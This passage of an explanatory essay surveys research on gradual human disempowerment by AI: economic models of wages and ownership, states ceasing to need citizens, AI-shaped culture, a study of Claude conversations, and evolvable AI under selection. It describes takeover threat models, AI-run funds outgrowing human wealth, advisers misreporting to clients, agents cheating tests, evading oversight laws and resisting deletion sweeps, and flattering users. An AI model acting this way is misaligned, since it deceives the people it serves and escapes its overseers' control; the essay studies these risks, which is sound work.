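Such a price rise could happen if AI-run companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppliers might also stop making goods with few paying customers left, and the infrastructure behind them would decay. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen unevenly, with some necessities becoming scarce while entertainment stays abundant. Relative disempowerment could therefore become absolute without anyone deciding that it should. It would also be difficult to reverse by economic means, because people with 2% of income would be bidding against the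 holders of the other 98%.

### Wages when AI can do all the work

Economists have modelled what happens to workers in these conditions, and they are somewhat more optimistic about wages than about labour's share of income. In Restrepo (2025), *We Won't be Missed*, people or computers can do any job, and a computer needs a certain amount of computing power, $\alpha$, to match one worker. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, and assuming for simplicity that all workers have the same skill, output is

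$$Y = A\,(Q + \alpha H),$$

where $Q$ is the total computing power, $H$ is the number of workers and $A$ is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker frees $\alpha$ units of computing power for other uses, so the wage is $A\alpha$. Labour's share of income is

$$\frac{\alpha H}{Q + \alpha H}.$$

The wage stays the same as $Q$ grows, but labour's share of income falls towards zero. When computing power is 99 times what it would take to replace every worker, labour gets 1%. Some jobs, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, might stay with people indefinitely, but they would pay less than $A\alpha$, since otherwise it would be worth automating them.

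Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce as they did before and earn their old wages. If markets put workers where they add most to output, the same workers must add at least as much in the AI economy, and competition makes firms pay them accordingly.

The argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, people in the AI-free zone have to compete with the AI economy for it, and the guarantee fails. Kulveit and colleagues call much the same danger absolute disempowerment. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, the sum of wages and returns to land would still rise. People own the land, so they would benefit. That may be right, but the case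 for optimism then depends on what people own rather than what they can earn.

In *The Future of Work and Capital*, wages fall to zero because an extra hour of human work adds less and less to output as AGI capital accumulates. In Restrepo's model, human work always keeps some value because it saves computing power that has other uses. Labour's share of income eventually disappears in both models, but they differ on whether workers would still earn a meaningful wage.

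Even in Restrepo's model, some workers could do very badly. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each skill gradually and wages change smoothly. But if computing power is plentiful and automation is limited by algorithms, a breakthrough can suddenly automate the last task in a profession, and wages there drop at once. Rising wages would not be good evidence that workers were safe, because Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a path on which wages rise during early automation and then collapse before it is complete.

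The shift could take a long time. Restrepo values a person's work at up to $10^{15}$–$10^{18}$ calculations per second, based on estimates of the brain's computing power, and puts the capacity of the world's computers at about $10^{21}$. At the low end, the work of 8 billion people would be worth $8 \times 10^{24}$ calculations per second, so capacity would have to grow about 8,000-fold before labour's share fell to half. But a machine may need much less computing than a whole brain to do someone's job, in which case both the share and the wage would fall sooner.

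Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reach a similar conclusion about labour's share by asking why capital does not already receive most income. Extra machines have been of little use without extra people to run them, so investment has tended to raise wages, and capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. If robots can run the machines, that limit disappears and capital's share approaches 100%. But if automation were incomplete and a few important tasks still needed people, demand for those tasks would soar and labour's share might even rise.

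Not all economists accept this picture. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, identifies several issues in the argument, including how easily machines can replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. If robots wear out quickly, their owner must spend more of what they earn on replacing them.

### What the figures show so far

Labour's share in the United States fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to official figures reported in Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. In the third quarter, the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, a fall of just under one percentage point, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026). These figures cover only businesses outside farming, so they are not directly comparable with the 60% of GDP that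 Kulveit and colleagues use.

AI can't explain most of the fall in workers' share of US income. According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, which was long before AI could do much office work. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that recent productivity gains predate AI.

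Labour's share fell by 11 percentage points in 26 years, which weakens the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that it has been remarkably stable for over a century. The share can change a lot even without machines that replace workers in general. But Kulveit and colleagues also describe consumer spending as fairly stable at around 70% of GDP. So far, a smaller share for workers has not meant a smaller role for people as customers, presumably because the income that workers lost went to other people.

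### Whether people could live as owners

The main reply to the economic scenario is that if people own the companies, dividends can replace wages. In an economy growing as fast as these models allow, even a small shareholding could pay for a comfortable life.

Many people have no such holding. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. About half of the poorer half's wealth is housing, which would gain little from automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For American incomes it is now 0.42, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could raise it to about 0.95, and higher still if the rich go on saving more and earning better returns.

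That would be a terrible outcome for most people, but it would leave human beings in charge of the economy. For AI minds to dominate it, wealth would have to pass to entities that AI systems run for purposes of their own. Suppose such entities hold 1% of all wealth and their wealth grows faster than human wealth by a fixed gap, $g$. The ratio of AI-run to human wealth after $t$ years is then

$$\frac{1}{99}\,e^{gt},$$

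which reaches one, meaning half of all wealth, when $t = \ln(99)/g$.

| Gap in annual growth | Years for the AI-run share to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 153 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 |
| 30 percentage points | 15 |

The starting share has less effect than one might expect. Even if AI-run entities began with only 0.1%, they would reach half in 69 years at a gap of 10 percentage points. Keeping their initial holdings small would delay this somewhat, but the most important factor is whether a gap exists and lasts.

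Even if people invest as well as AI-run entities, their wealth could grow more slowly because they consume some of it. If both earn 5% a year, but people spend 3% of their wealth and the AI-run entities reinvest everything, people's wealth grows 3 percentage points more slowly each year. In a faster-growing economy with returns of 50%, the gap would be 30 points if people spent three-fifths of their income.

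A gap like this lasts only if people's spending keeps rising with their wealth. Suppose they spend half of their investment income in the first year and the same amount every year after that. Their wealth soon grows so large that the spending hardly affects it. With equal returns, the AI-run share rises from 1% to just under 2% and stays there.

The calculation also treats all people as one investor. If the owners of a tenth of human wealth saved and invested exactly as the AI-run entities did, the AI-run share could never pass about 9%, and those owners would end up with nearly all the rest. Trammell and Patel expect something like this among people, with most wealth going to those who start rich, save the most and take the right amount of risk for long-run growth. Humanity as a whole could therefore keep most of the world's wealth while the great majority of people kept almost none.

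Restricted access to investments is another possible cause. Young companies often grow fastest while they are private, when most savers can't buy their shares. Trammell and Patel put the share of American corporate capital in private companies at 19%, up from 8% in 2000. But the same restrictions would usually apply to AI-run investors, so they would first widen the gap between rich people and everyone else. They would help AI-run entities mainly where the private company was itself AI-run, reinvested its profits and never sold shares to outsiders.

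This makes entities with no real owner the most worrying case. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that effectively own themselves. One of Critch's stories features decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that hold digital money and make contracts without a human manager. Even without new laws on AI property, a family trust can limit what its beneficiaries spend. American foundations generally have to spend 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel note that this would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. An AI managing such a fund on a dead founder's instructions could keep reinvesting for a century, with no living person entitled to redirect the money.

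Ordinary AI workers are less likely to get rich, even if someone pays them. Anyone with enough computing power could make more copies, and competition between the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them little to save. A company with a patent or a dominant network can earn more than its costs for much longer, so AIs seem more likely to build wealth through companies and funds.

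AI advisers could close part of the gap. Trammell and Patel expect that people with the same budget for investment advice would get equally good AI advice, so human owners would not have to understand the markets themselves. But an adviser can't make its clients spend less, or get them a stake in a company that doesn't want outside investors. The adviser also has to act in the client's interest, and Christiano doubts that it would. Clients can check their returns fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to check whether money given to a cause or a political campaign achieved what the adviser reports. The strength of the ownership reply therefore probably depends on how well ordinary commercial AI is aligned. If it is aligned well, people with assets should be able to stay competitive for a very long time.

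### Who would enforce the claims

Retirees are the best existing example of people living on what they own. They do no paid work, and many know little about the companies in their pension funds, but they still receive their money because courts and governments enforce their claims. Supporters of the ownership reply can fairly say that a worker's savings already depend on the state just as much. On this view, replacing wages with dividends would not create a new weakness.

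But workers who lose their savings today can rebuild them by working. In an economy that has no use for their labour, one theft or hostile law could ruin them permanently. Trammell and Patel similarly argue that families that squander their wealth would have almost no way to recover it. Today's workers also have a reason to respect retirees' claims, because they expect to retire one day themselves. An AI-run company would have no similar reason.

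People with no assets would depend on the state even more directly. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from the gains, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. In one way this would be easier than redistribution is now, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, as Trammell and Patel observe. They think democracy could survive the change if people planned for it. It is less clear whether states would keep looking after citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

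Even a government willing to tax this wealth could struggle to collect it. Owners can move new investment abroad, and robot factories that need no local workers could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel consider an investor who has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a return of 5% a year, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the capital as the other. At a return of 100%, it takes one year. If a government waited for clear evidence that people were losing ground, much of what it hoped to tax might already be elsewhere.

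## Gradual disempowerment: governments and culture stop depending on people

Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. They argue that it could happen even if no AI system ever schemes against people. One of their central worries is that states might stop looking after citizens they no longer need.

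### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests.
2. Votes and consumer spending help to keep them that way, and so does the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. A system that relies more on AI and less on people will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, which can pull the system even further from what people want.
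5. When one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

Most of the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a broadcaster or a church needs an audience. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers may decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or quietly drop it. Rulers who must allow for this tend to treat people better than they otherwise would, even in countries without elections.

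Taxes are the simplest example. If households supply 80% of a government's revenue and withhold a tenth of their taxes in protest, the government loses 8% of its revenue. If automated companies supply 95% and households only the other 5%, the same protest costs the government 0.5%.

Oil-rich states are probably the closest existing comparison. Saudi Arabia pays for generous public services largely from oil and gives its citizens little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway still taxes its people heavily, and both countries still need human soldiers, teachers and officials. Every state so far has needed people for at least some of this work.

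Governments also spend a great deal on people who will never work or fight, such as those with severe disabilities, so states do not look after people only because they need them. However, these citizens have relatives and fellow voters whom the state does need, and full automation would remove the state's need for nearly everyone at once.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

Suppose a democracy replaces its shrinking income-tax revenue with a tax on AI companies' profits, and within a decade this tax pays for most public spending, including a basic income. The finance ministry then has a strong reason to care whether AI companies are growing and a much weaker one to care whether citizens are healthy or well educated. When the companies ask for land, electricity or lighter regulation, refusing would leave less money for the basic income, so even a politician who cared only about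 voters' welfare would find it hard to say no.

In this scenario, the civil service starts using AI to draft its rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to consult AI about which laws to pass, how to word them and eventually what existing law means. Suppose a department has 20 officials who can each check 50 pages a day. At first the AI drafts 1,000 pages a day and the officials check them all. If the volume doubles every year, after five years they can check only about 3% of it. They approve the rest without reading it, or on the advice of another AI.

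Everyone in this scenario obeys the law, and officials keep their posts. The minister can still reject any draft, but doing so might hold up a hospital budget, and the minister couldn't explain what was wrong with it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, summarising the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, describes officials who realise that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. It also describes a company board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had a better strategy. Deferring to the AI can be the right decision every time, so it is difficult to say when people should have stopped.

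Voters could still elect a party that promised to give the work back to people. The party would need staff who could run a tax office, and if the government had stopped training them years earlier, the party might have to ask the AI for a plan. If voters tried a revolution instead, they would face security forces that no longer relied on human soldiers. According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, Kulveit and colleagues assume that such forces could hold off a revolution, and they compare people in the worst case to "cattle in an industrial farm".

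Random checks would help more than the 3% figure suggests. If one page in a hundred contains something harmful, officials who read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day should see about ten harmful ones. Recognising the harm would be difficult, particularly once each rule refers to dozens of others that nobody has read. Whether people gradually lose power over the state therefore seems to depend less on how much AI writes than on whether they can still understand a sample of it.

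### How culture could turn against people

Ideas, customs and stories spread when people copy them, but until now a belief that stopped its followers from working, eating or raising children has tended to disappear along with them. If AI did the work, a society could adopt such a belief and keep running. For example, a movement that taught people to be ashamed of human judgement would do no damage to an automated economy.

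AI would also make much of the culture that people consume. Media companies could use AI to produce increasingly addictive entertainment, and the same techniques could later influence elections.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts the point about the lost limit but doubts that it would lead to disaster. He studies how AI could help small groups seize power, and he expects people to keep most of the money and therefore to decide which culture sells. He also thinks that people exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who were flourishing.

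Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can change what the audience wants. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money influence American political debate and some of its richest participants. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs making the culture. But owners mostly want a profit. Shareholders in a company that makes addictive videos may well keep their own children from watching them, and another of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money.

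### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

There is now some evidence on how individual conversations with AI affect people's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered under this definition.

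A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly loose standard on such a short scale.

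| What the conversation could distort | A severe case | Rate of severe potential | Rate of signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

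The last column can show a higher rate than the one before it because it also includes cases with moderate potential. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the rate for legal and government matters was about 3%. In most of the worrying cases, users asked what to do or whether they were right and the AI obliged, without pushing them towards anything.

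The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. New models came out at about the same time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. The researchers could not separate these causes.

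Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowering potential more often than to others. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, and these users often said they regretted it. But people who had apparently come to believe something false stayed satisfied. A company that trained its AI only on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, a scoring model of the kind developers use in training neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers overall.

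These results are useful evidence about individual users but show very little about society. The researchers studied one company's consumer product and looked at each conversation separately, so they could not track how anyone's dependence grew over several months. They also did not measure who makes decisions in ministries or newsrooms. Sharma and colleagues note that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without individual disempowerment. For example, a government could stop needing its citizens even if they all had accurate beliefs.

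They do suggest a possible link. Before AI replaces people entirely, people who use AI will compete against people who don't. If those who use AI are more productive but their work reflects their values less well, competition will still spread that work through the economy and culture.

### How the three systems affect one another

Economic power can buy political influence and shape the stories people hear, which affect how they vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect people's loss of influence in one system to spread to the others. An AI company that pays most of a country's taxes could win favourable laws, and AI-made news could present those laws as common sense.

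The same connections could protect people. Voters could make the state tax the companies, and the state could use the money to fund independent media. Davidson asks why three systems that start out serving people would not keep each other doing so. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that they could just as easily go wrong together. The co-author was most concerned about the spread of the idea that people should hand over as much power to AI as possible, as quickly as possible.

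Using one system to fix another also has a drawback. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, among other remedies, but these would give the state a reason to favour AI companies. That doesn't make the taxes a bad idea, since the alternative might be poverty, but they would make keeping control of the state much more important.

### Does everyone lose power, or only most people?

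Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He agrees that states could neglect citizens whose labour they don't need. But he finds it hard to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would lose control too. If their AI is aligned, it can warn them that they are about to lose power. There may be only dozens of them, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they should be able to agree on limits and punish anyone who breaks them. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

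Kulveit replied mainly by asking whom the AI would be aligned with. A government's AI could serve the government as an institution, in which case no particular person would control it and officials would end up approving whatever it produced. Or it could serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist that. He also rejects the idea that dozens of people control large states and companies. In his view, the person nominally in charge is often more like a servant of the institution.

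Davidson then asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, and why an AI serving the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people. A partial answer is that an institution's everyday targets can differ from its formal purpose. An AI in a benefits office might be asked to reduce costs and appeals, and do both by making appeals harder to file. If that counts as misalignment, Davidson is right that the scenario requires it. But the AI's developer might find nothing wrong, because the system would be doing what the office had asked.

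Another co-author argued that leaders might give up power knowingly. Some would accept a deal that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Leaders who refused could fall behind those who accepted, and even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the benefits. Aligned AI might also perform worse than misaligned AI, so competition could stop companies from using it even if they knew how to build it. Davidson replied that a leader with aligned AI could hand over to a system that represented human interests. That removes much of the danger from the hundred-year deal, but companies might still choose worse-aligned systems because they perform better.

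Davidson also tried to build the strongest case against his own position. In it, about 20 leading AI companies sell to several rival blocs of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies gradually stop offering AI that is truthful about subjects that make the companies look bad. Eventually anyone who wants to compete must use systems that divert over 99% of their output to their own ends. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but still thought cultural change on that scale unlikely.

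He would also leave most work on the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, probably with AI's help. He doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, since even moderately aligned systems could do years' worth of alignment research. Waiting is a reasonable bet if people keep the ability to change course, but in the example of the tax-funded state, they lose much of that ability before anything has obviously gone wrong.

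### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit compares what might happen to people with what happened to the British monarchy. HM Revenue & Customs, Britain's tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs since around the 13th century. Kings once had a large say over these taxes and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls them. AI-run institutions might similarly keep acting in the name of voters or shareholders who had lost any real say.

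A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, opponents overthrew James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully, partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. By this analogy, AI would violently take over some countries and the rest would surrender, which is close to the usual takeover scenario.

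The commenter thought persuasion was a better parallel. Commoners wrote many of the best books, and aristocrats who read them sometimes came to believe that they should have less power. But the court of Louis XVI tolerated Voltaire because few writers on its own side were as witty. Even if groups that favoured human control funded only 1% of AI-made content, their content might be about as engaging as the rest, and people could choose it.

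The history also supports the premise that a government's need for people gives them influence over it. Charles I ruled without Parliament for eleven years but recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war. Parliament was powerful largely because the king depended on it for taxes. A government that lived on AI profits would have the independence Charles wanted, and its citizens would lose the leverage that taxes gave Parliament.

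The comparison is weaker on how the change would happen. People who hold formal power tend to notice when they are losing it, and the kings who fought back lost to opponents with armies. AI systems that never sought power would presumably not raise an army to keep it, so a president or a population that wanted control back might simply take it. The main obstacle would be that people might be unwilling to shut down the systems that supplied their food and income.

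### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that gradual scenarios badly underestimate resistance. He criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, smaller harms build up, including manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Together they weaken society's ability to recover, until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. Her scenario could therefore end without a lasting AI society, whereas the one by Kulveit and colleagues could leave AI-run institutions working.

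Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In real societies, people also form opinions about what is happening and act on them, correct or not. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could lead people to restrict it long before it could.

Jedlička cites as precedents the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recent examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, and the 2023 strike by American screenwriters, who demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks today's threatened workers may be better at organising than the Luddites, because many are highly skilled professionals. He also expects opposition from "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods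 depend on the industry, so a serious political conflict could follow.

This is a strong objection to any scenario in which people do not resist. But some of the examples also support Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters could pressure studios because the studios still needed writers. Strikes and tax protests work by withholding something an institution needs, so they become less effective as automation advances.

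A toy model shows what this implies. Let $x$ be the share of an institution's work that still needs people. Automation removes a fraction $a$ of that share each year, and opposition wins some of it back. Opposition requires a grievance, which grows as people lose work, and leverage, which shrinks. If $b$ is the strength of the opposition, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -ax + bx(1-x).$$

If $b$ is larger than $a$, the human share settles at $1 - a/b$; otherwise it falls towards zero. With $b = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, people keep half of the work. If automation goes twice as fast ($a = 0.2$), they eventually lose all of it.

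The model leaves out elections. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so as long as governments obey election results, voters can always win some of the work back and the human share never has to reach zero. Much of Jedlička's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is about whether a government would keep obeying voters it no longer needed.

Events up to August 2026 don't settle this. The protests contradict the idea of a passive public, but Jedlička judged them too small to halt the spread of AI. He also contrasts the European Union's stricter rules and China's binding ones with a largely voluntary approach in the United States. These differences make a uniform worldwide slide less likely, and places that keep people in charge could serve as examples for the rest. But the pressure to copy places with looser rules, which Critch describes, would work against this.

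The content of the laws will matter as much as their number. Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring human oversight, but a ministry could comply by having an official sign drafts that nobody had read. A stronger law might require each essential service to keep enough trained staff to run without AI, and to demonstrate this once a year by doing so. That would be expensive, and voters would have to insist on it while the AI was still working well.

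## Evolvable AI: selection favours systems that spread

When a company picks one AI system over another, that system gets more use and developers are more likely to build on it. Over many rounds, such choices could change what AI systems are like without anyone planning it. The systems that spread best would become the most common, whether they spread by serving people or in some other way. Laws requiring human oversight might then work less well than intended, because systems that evaded the laws would multiply faster than those that obeyed.

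### What natural selection requires

Natural selection needs things that reproduce. *The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three further conditions: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must inherit whatever made their parents successful. None of this requires DNA or living cells.

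Small advantages compound quickly. If two versions of an AI agent start out equally common and people copy one of them 10% more often in each round, that version makes up more than 99% of all copies after 50 rounds. The advantage might come from better answers, a lower price or a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

| Condition | How AI systems meet it in 2026 | Who mostly decides |
|---|---|---|
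| Copying | A model's weights are a file, which a computer can duplicate exactly | Developers, and anyone who downloads a public model |
| Inheritance | New versions reuse earlier weights, prompts, memories or code | Developers and users |
| Variation | People retrain and merge models, and software searches for better prompts | Developers and users, partly through automated search |
| Unequal success | Some versions win more customers or score higher on tests | Customers and developers |

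Unlike in living things, new variants in AI mostly come from deliberate changes. Computers copy files so accurately that accidents produce almost no new variants, and Boudry and Friederich note that this is why most computer viruses spread without evolving. Some AI systems now make deliberate changes themselves. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, an agent system that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs.

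AI therefore already meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does a herd of dairy cows whose farmer chooses which ones to breed, because the conditions don't specify who does the choosing. OpenAI decided what to build after GPT-4. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

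The current debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks published in 2023. In Boudry and Friederich's account, Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals are doing the same, and that they will adopt whichever agents work best. He expects those agents to be deceptive, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

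Hendrycks also doubts that evolution would make AI kind. In nature, altruism evolves mainly between relatives or between individuals who can return favours. AI would not be related to us, and an AI that surpassed people at everything would have little to gain from our favours. AI could also go through generations far faster than humans, or even viruses, so selfish traits might build up before people could respond.

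Unlike instrumental convergence, this argument doesn't require a system to plan anything. If one version of an agent happens to be harder to delete, it will be more common a year later because people deleted fewer of its copies.

The weakest step in the argument is from "works best" to "selfish". A company may well prefer an agent that deceives its competitors, but it has reason to reject one that deceives the company itself, if somebody notices the deception. Competition between businesses could therefore produce AI that is ruthless towards outsiders and loyal to its owner. That would be dangerous, but an economy full of such agents would still have human owners.

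### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a more detailed version of the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which systems compete in an open environment and selection favours whichever spread most.

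Breeding is an established method in computer science. A program called AutoML-Zero started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered central ideas in machine learning. A newer system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, picks a coding agent from its archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent is better at programming. As the agents get better at programming, they also get better at improving themselves, because that too requires writing code.

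Müller and colleagues think such systems are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming tests, so people still decide which agents have offspring. Boudry seems right about the existing system. But people choose the tests only once, and the system then applies them to versions that perhaps nobody has examined. An agent that found a way to cheat on the tests would have as many descendants as one that earned the same score without cheating.

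The best evidence about ecosystems comes from simple digital worlds. More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, in which small programs with no set goal copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, some programs became parasites, leaving out the resource-intensive copying steps and using those of their neighbours. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also emerged, and then cheats invaded them. In Avida, a later system, each program had its own protected memory and earned rewards for solving logic problems. Conflict between hosts and parasites in Avida repeatedly produced more complex abilities.

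These experiments show that selfish behaviour can evolve in software without intelligence or any instruction to be selfish. They are weaker evidence of how quickly it would appear in modern AI, because Tierra's programs were so tiny that a small change could easily produce a working parasite. A random change to a large model would probably do nothing or make it slightly worse.

However, AI evolution might not need random changes. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, because its developers can copy the trained weights into the next version. Biologists call this the inheritance of acquired traits, as if a blacksmith's children were born with strong arms because of their parent's work. Developers can also combine parts of different models, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. An AI that writes code could search public software for useful code to add to its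 successor. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* quotes Luc Steels, the AI researcher in the group, calling the potential speed "deeply alarming".

### Danger before human-level intelligence

Müller and colleagues think evolvable AI could become dangerous well before AI matches people at every task. The rabies virus is far simpler than any mammal, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria had no intentions, but the oxygen they produced made much of the Earth hostile to earlier forms of life. An AI that copied itself efficiently would compete with people for electricity and computing power even if it understood very little. *Robot Evolution* similarly argued in 2021 that physical robots could do serious harm with the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated as ants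 do.

Attempts to remove such a system could make it harder to remove. Suppose each sweep by a security tool deletes 99% of a rogue agent's ordinary copies but only half the copies of a resistant variant. After each sweep, the survivors multiply until the population is back to its old size. If one copy in 10,000 was resistant at the start, resistant copies make up 0.5% of the population after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. The effect requires a resistant variant, so an agent that made only exact copies of itself would be much easier to eliminate.

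The HUN-REN centre reports that the researchers want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, because selection would favour any systems that got through a gap. Weaker measures could still slow the spread of such systems, just as antibiotics remain useful despite resistance.

Müller and colleagues go further and suggest that evolvable AI could be a new "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the origin of multicellular life. They note two remaining gaps: people still maintain the machines, and AI does not yet evolve in an open-ended way, partly because developers restrict how they deploy it. If people still had to maintain the machines, even a very successful population of evolving AI would fail the survival test for detachment, because it would depend on human data centres as a parasite depends on its host.

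### The case for domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but they deny that AI is undergoing it. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI is more thoroughly domesticated than the house cat, which mostly chooses its own mates. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient, often by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Similarly, developers try to correct or withdraw models that deceive their users.

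They also argue that evolution comes in degrees. In its purest form, offspring inherit their parents' traits with small random changes, and nobody guides the outcome. AI developers, however, borrow ideas from their rivals, redesign whole systems at once and can partly predict what a change will do. The more foresight developers use, the less reason there is to expect the results that evolution produced in the wild.

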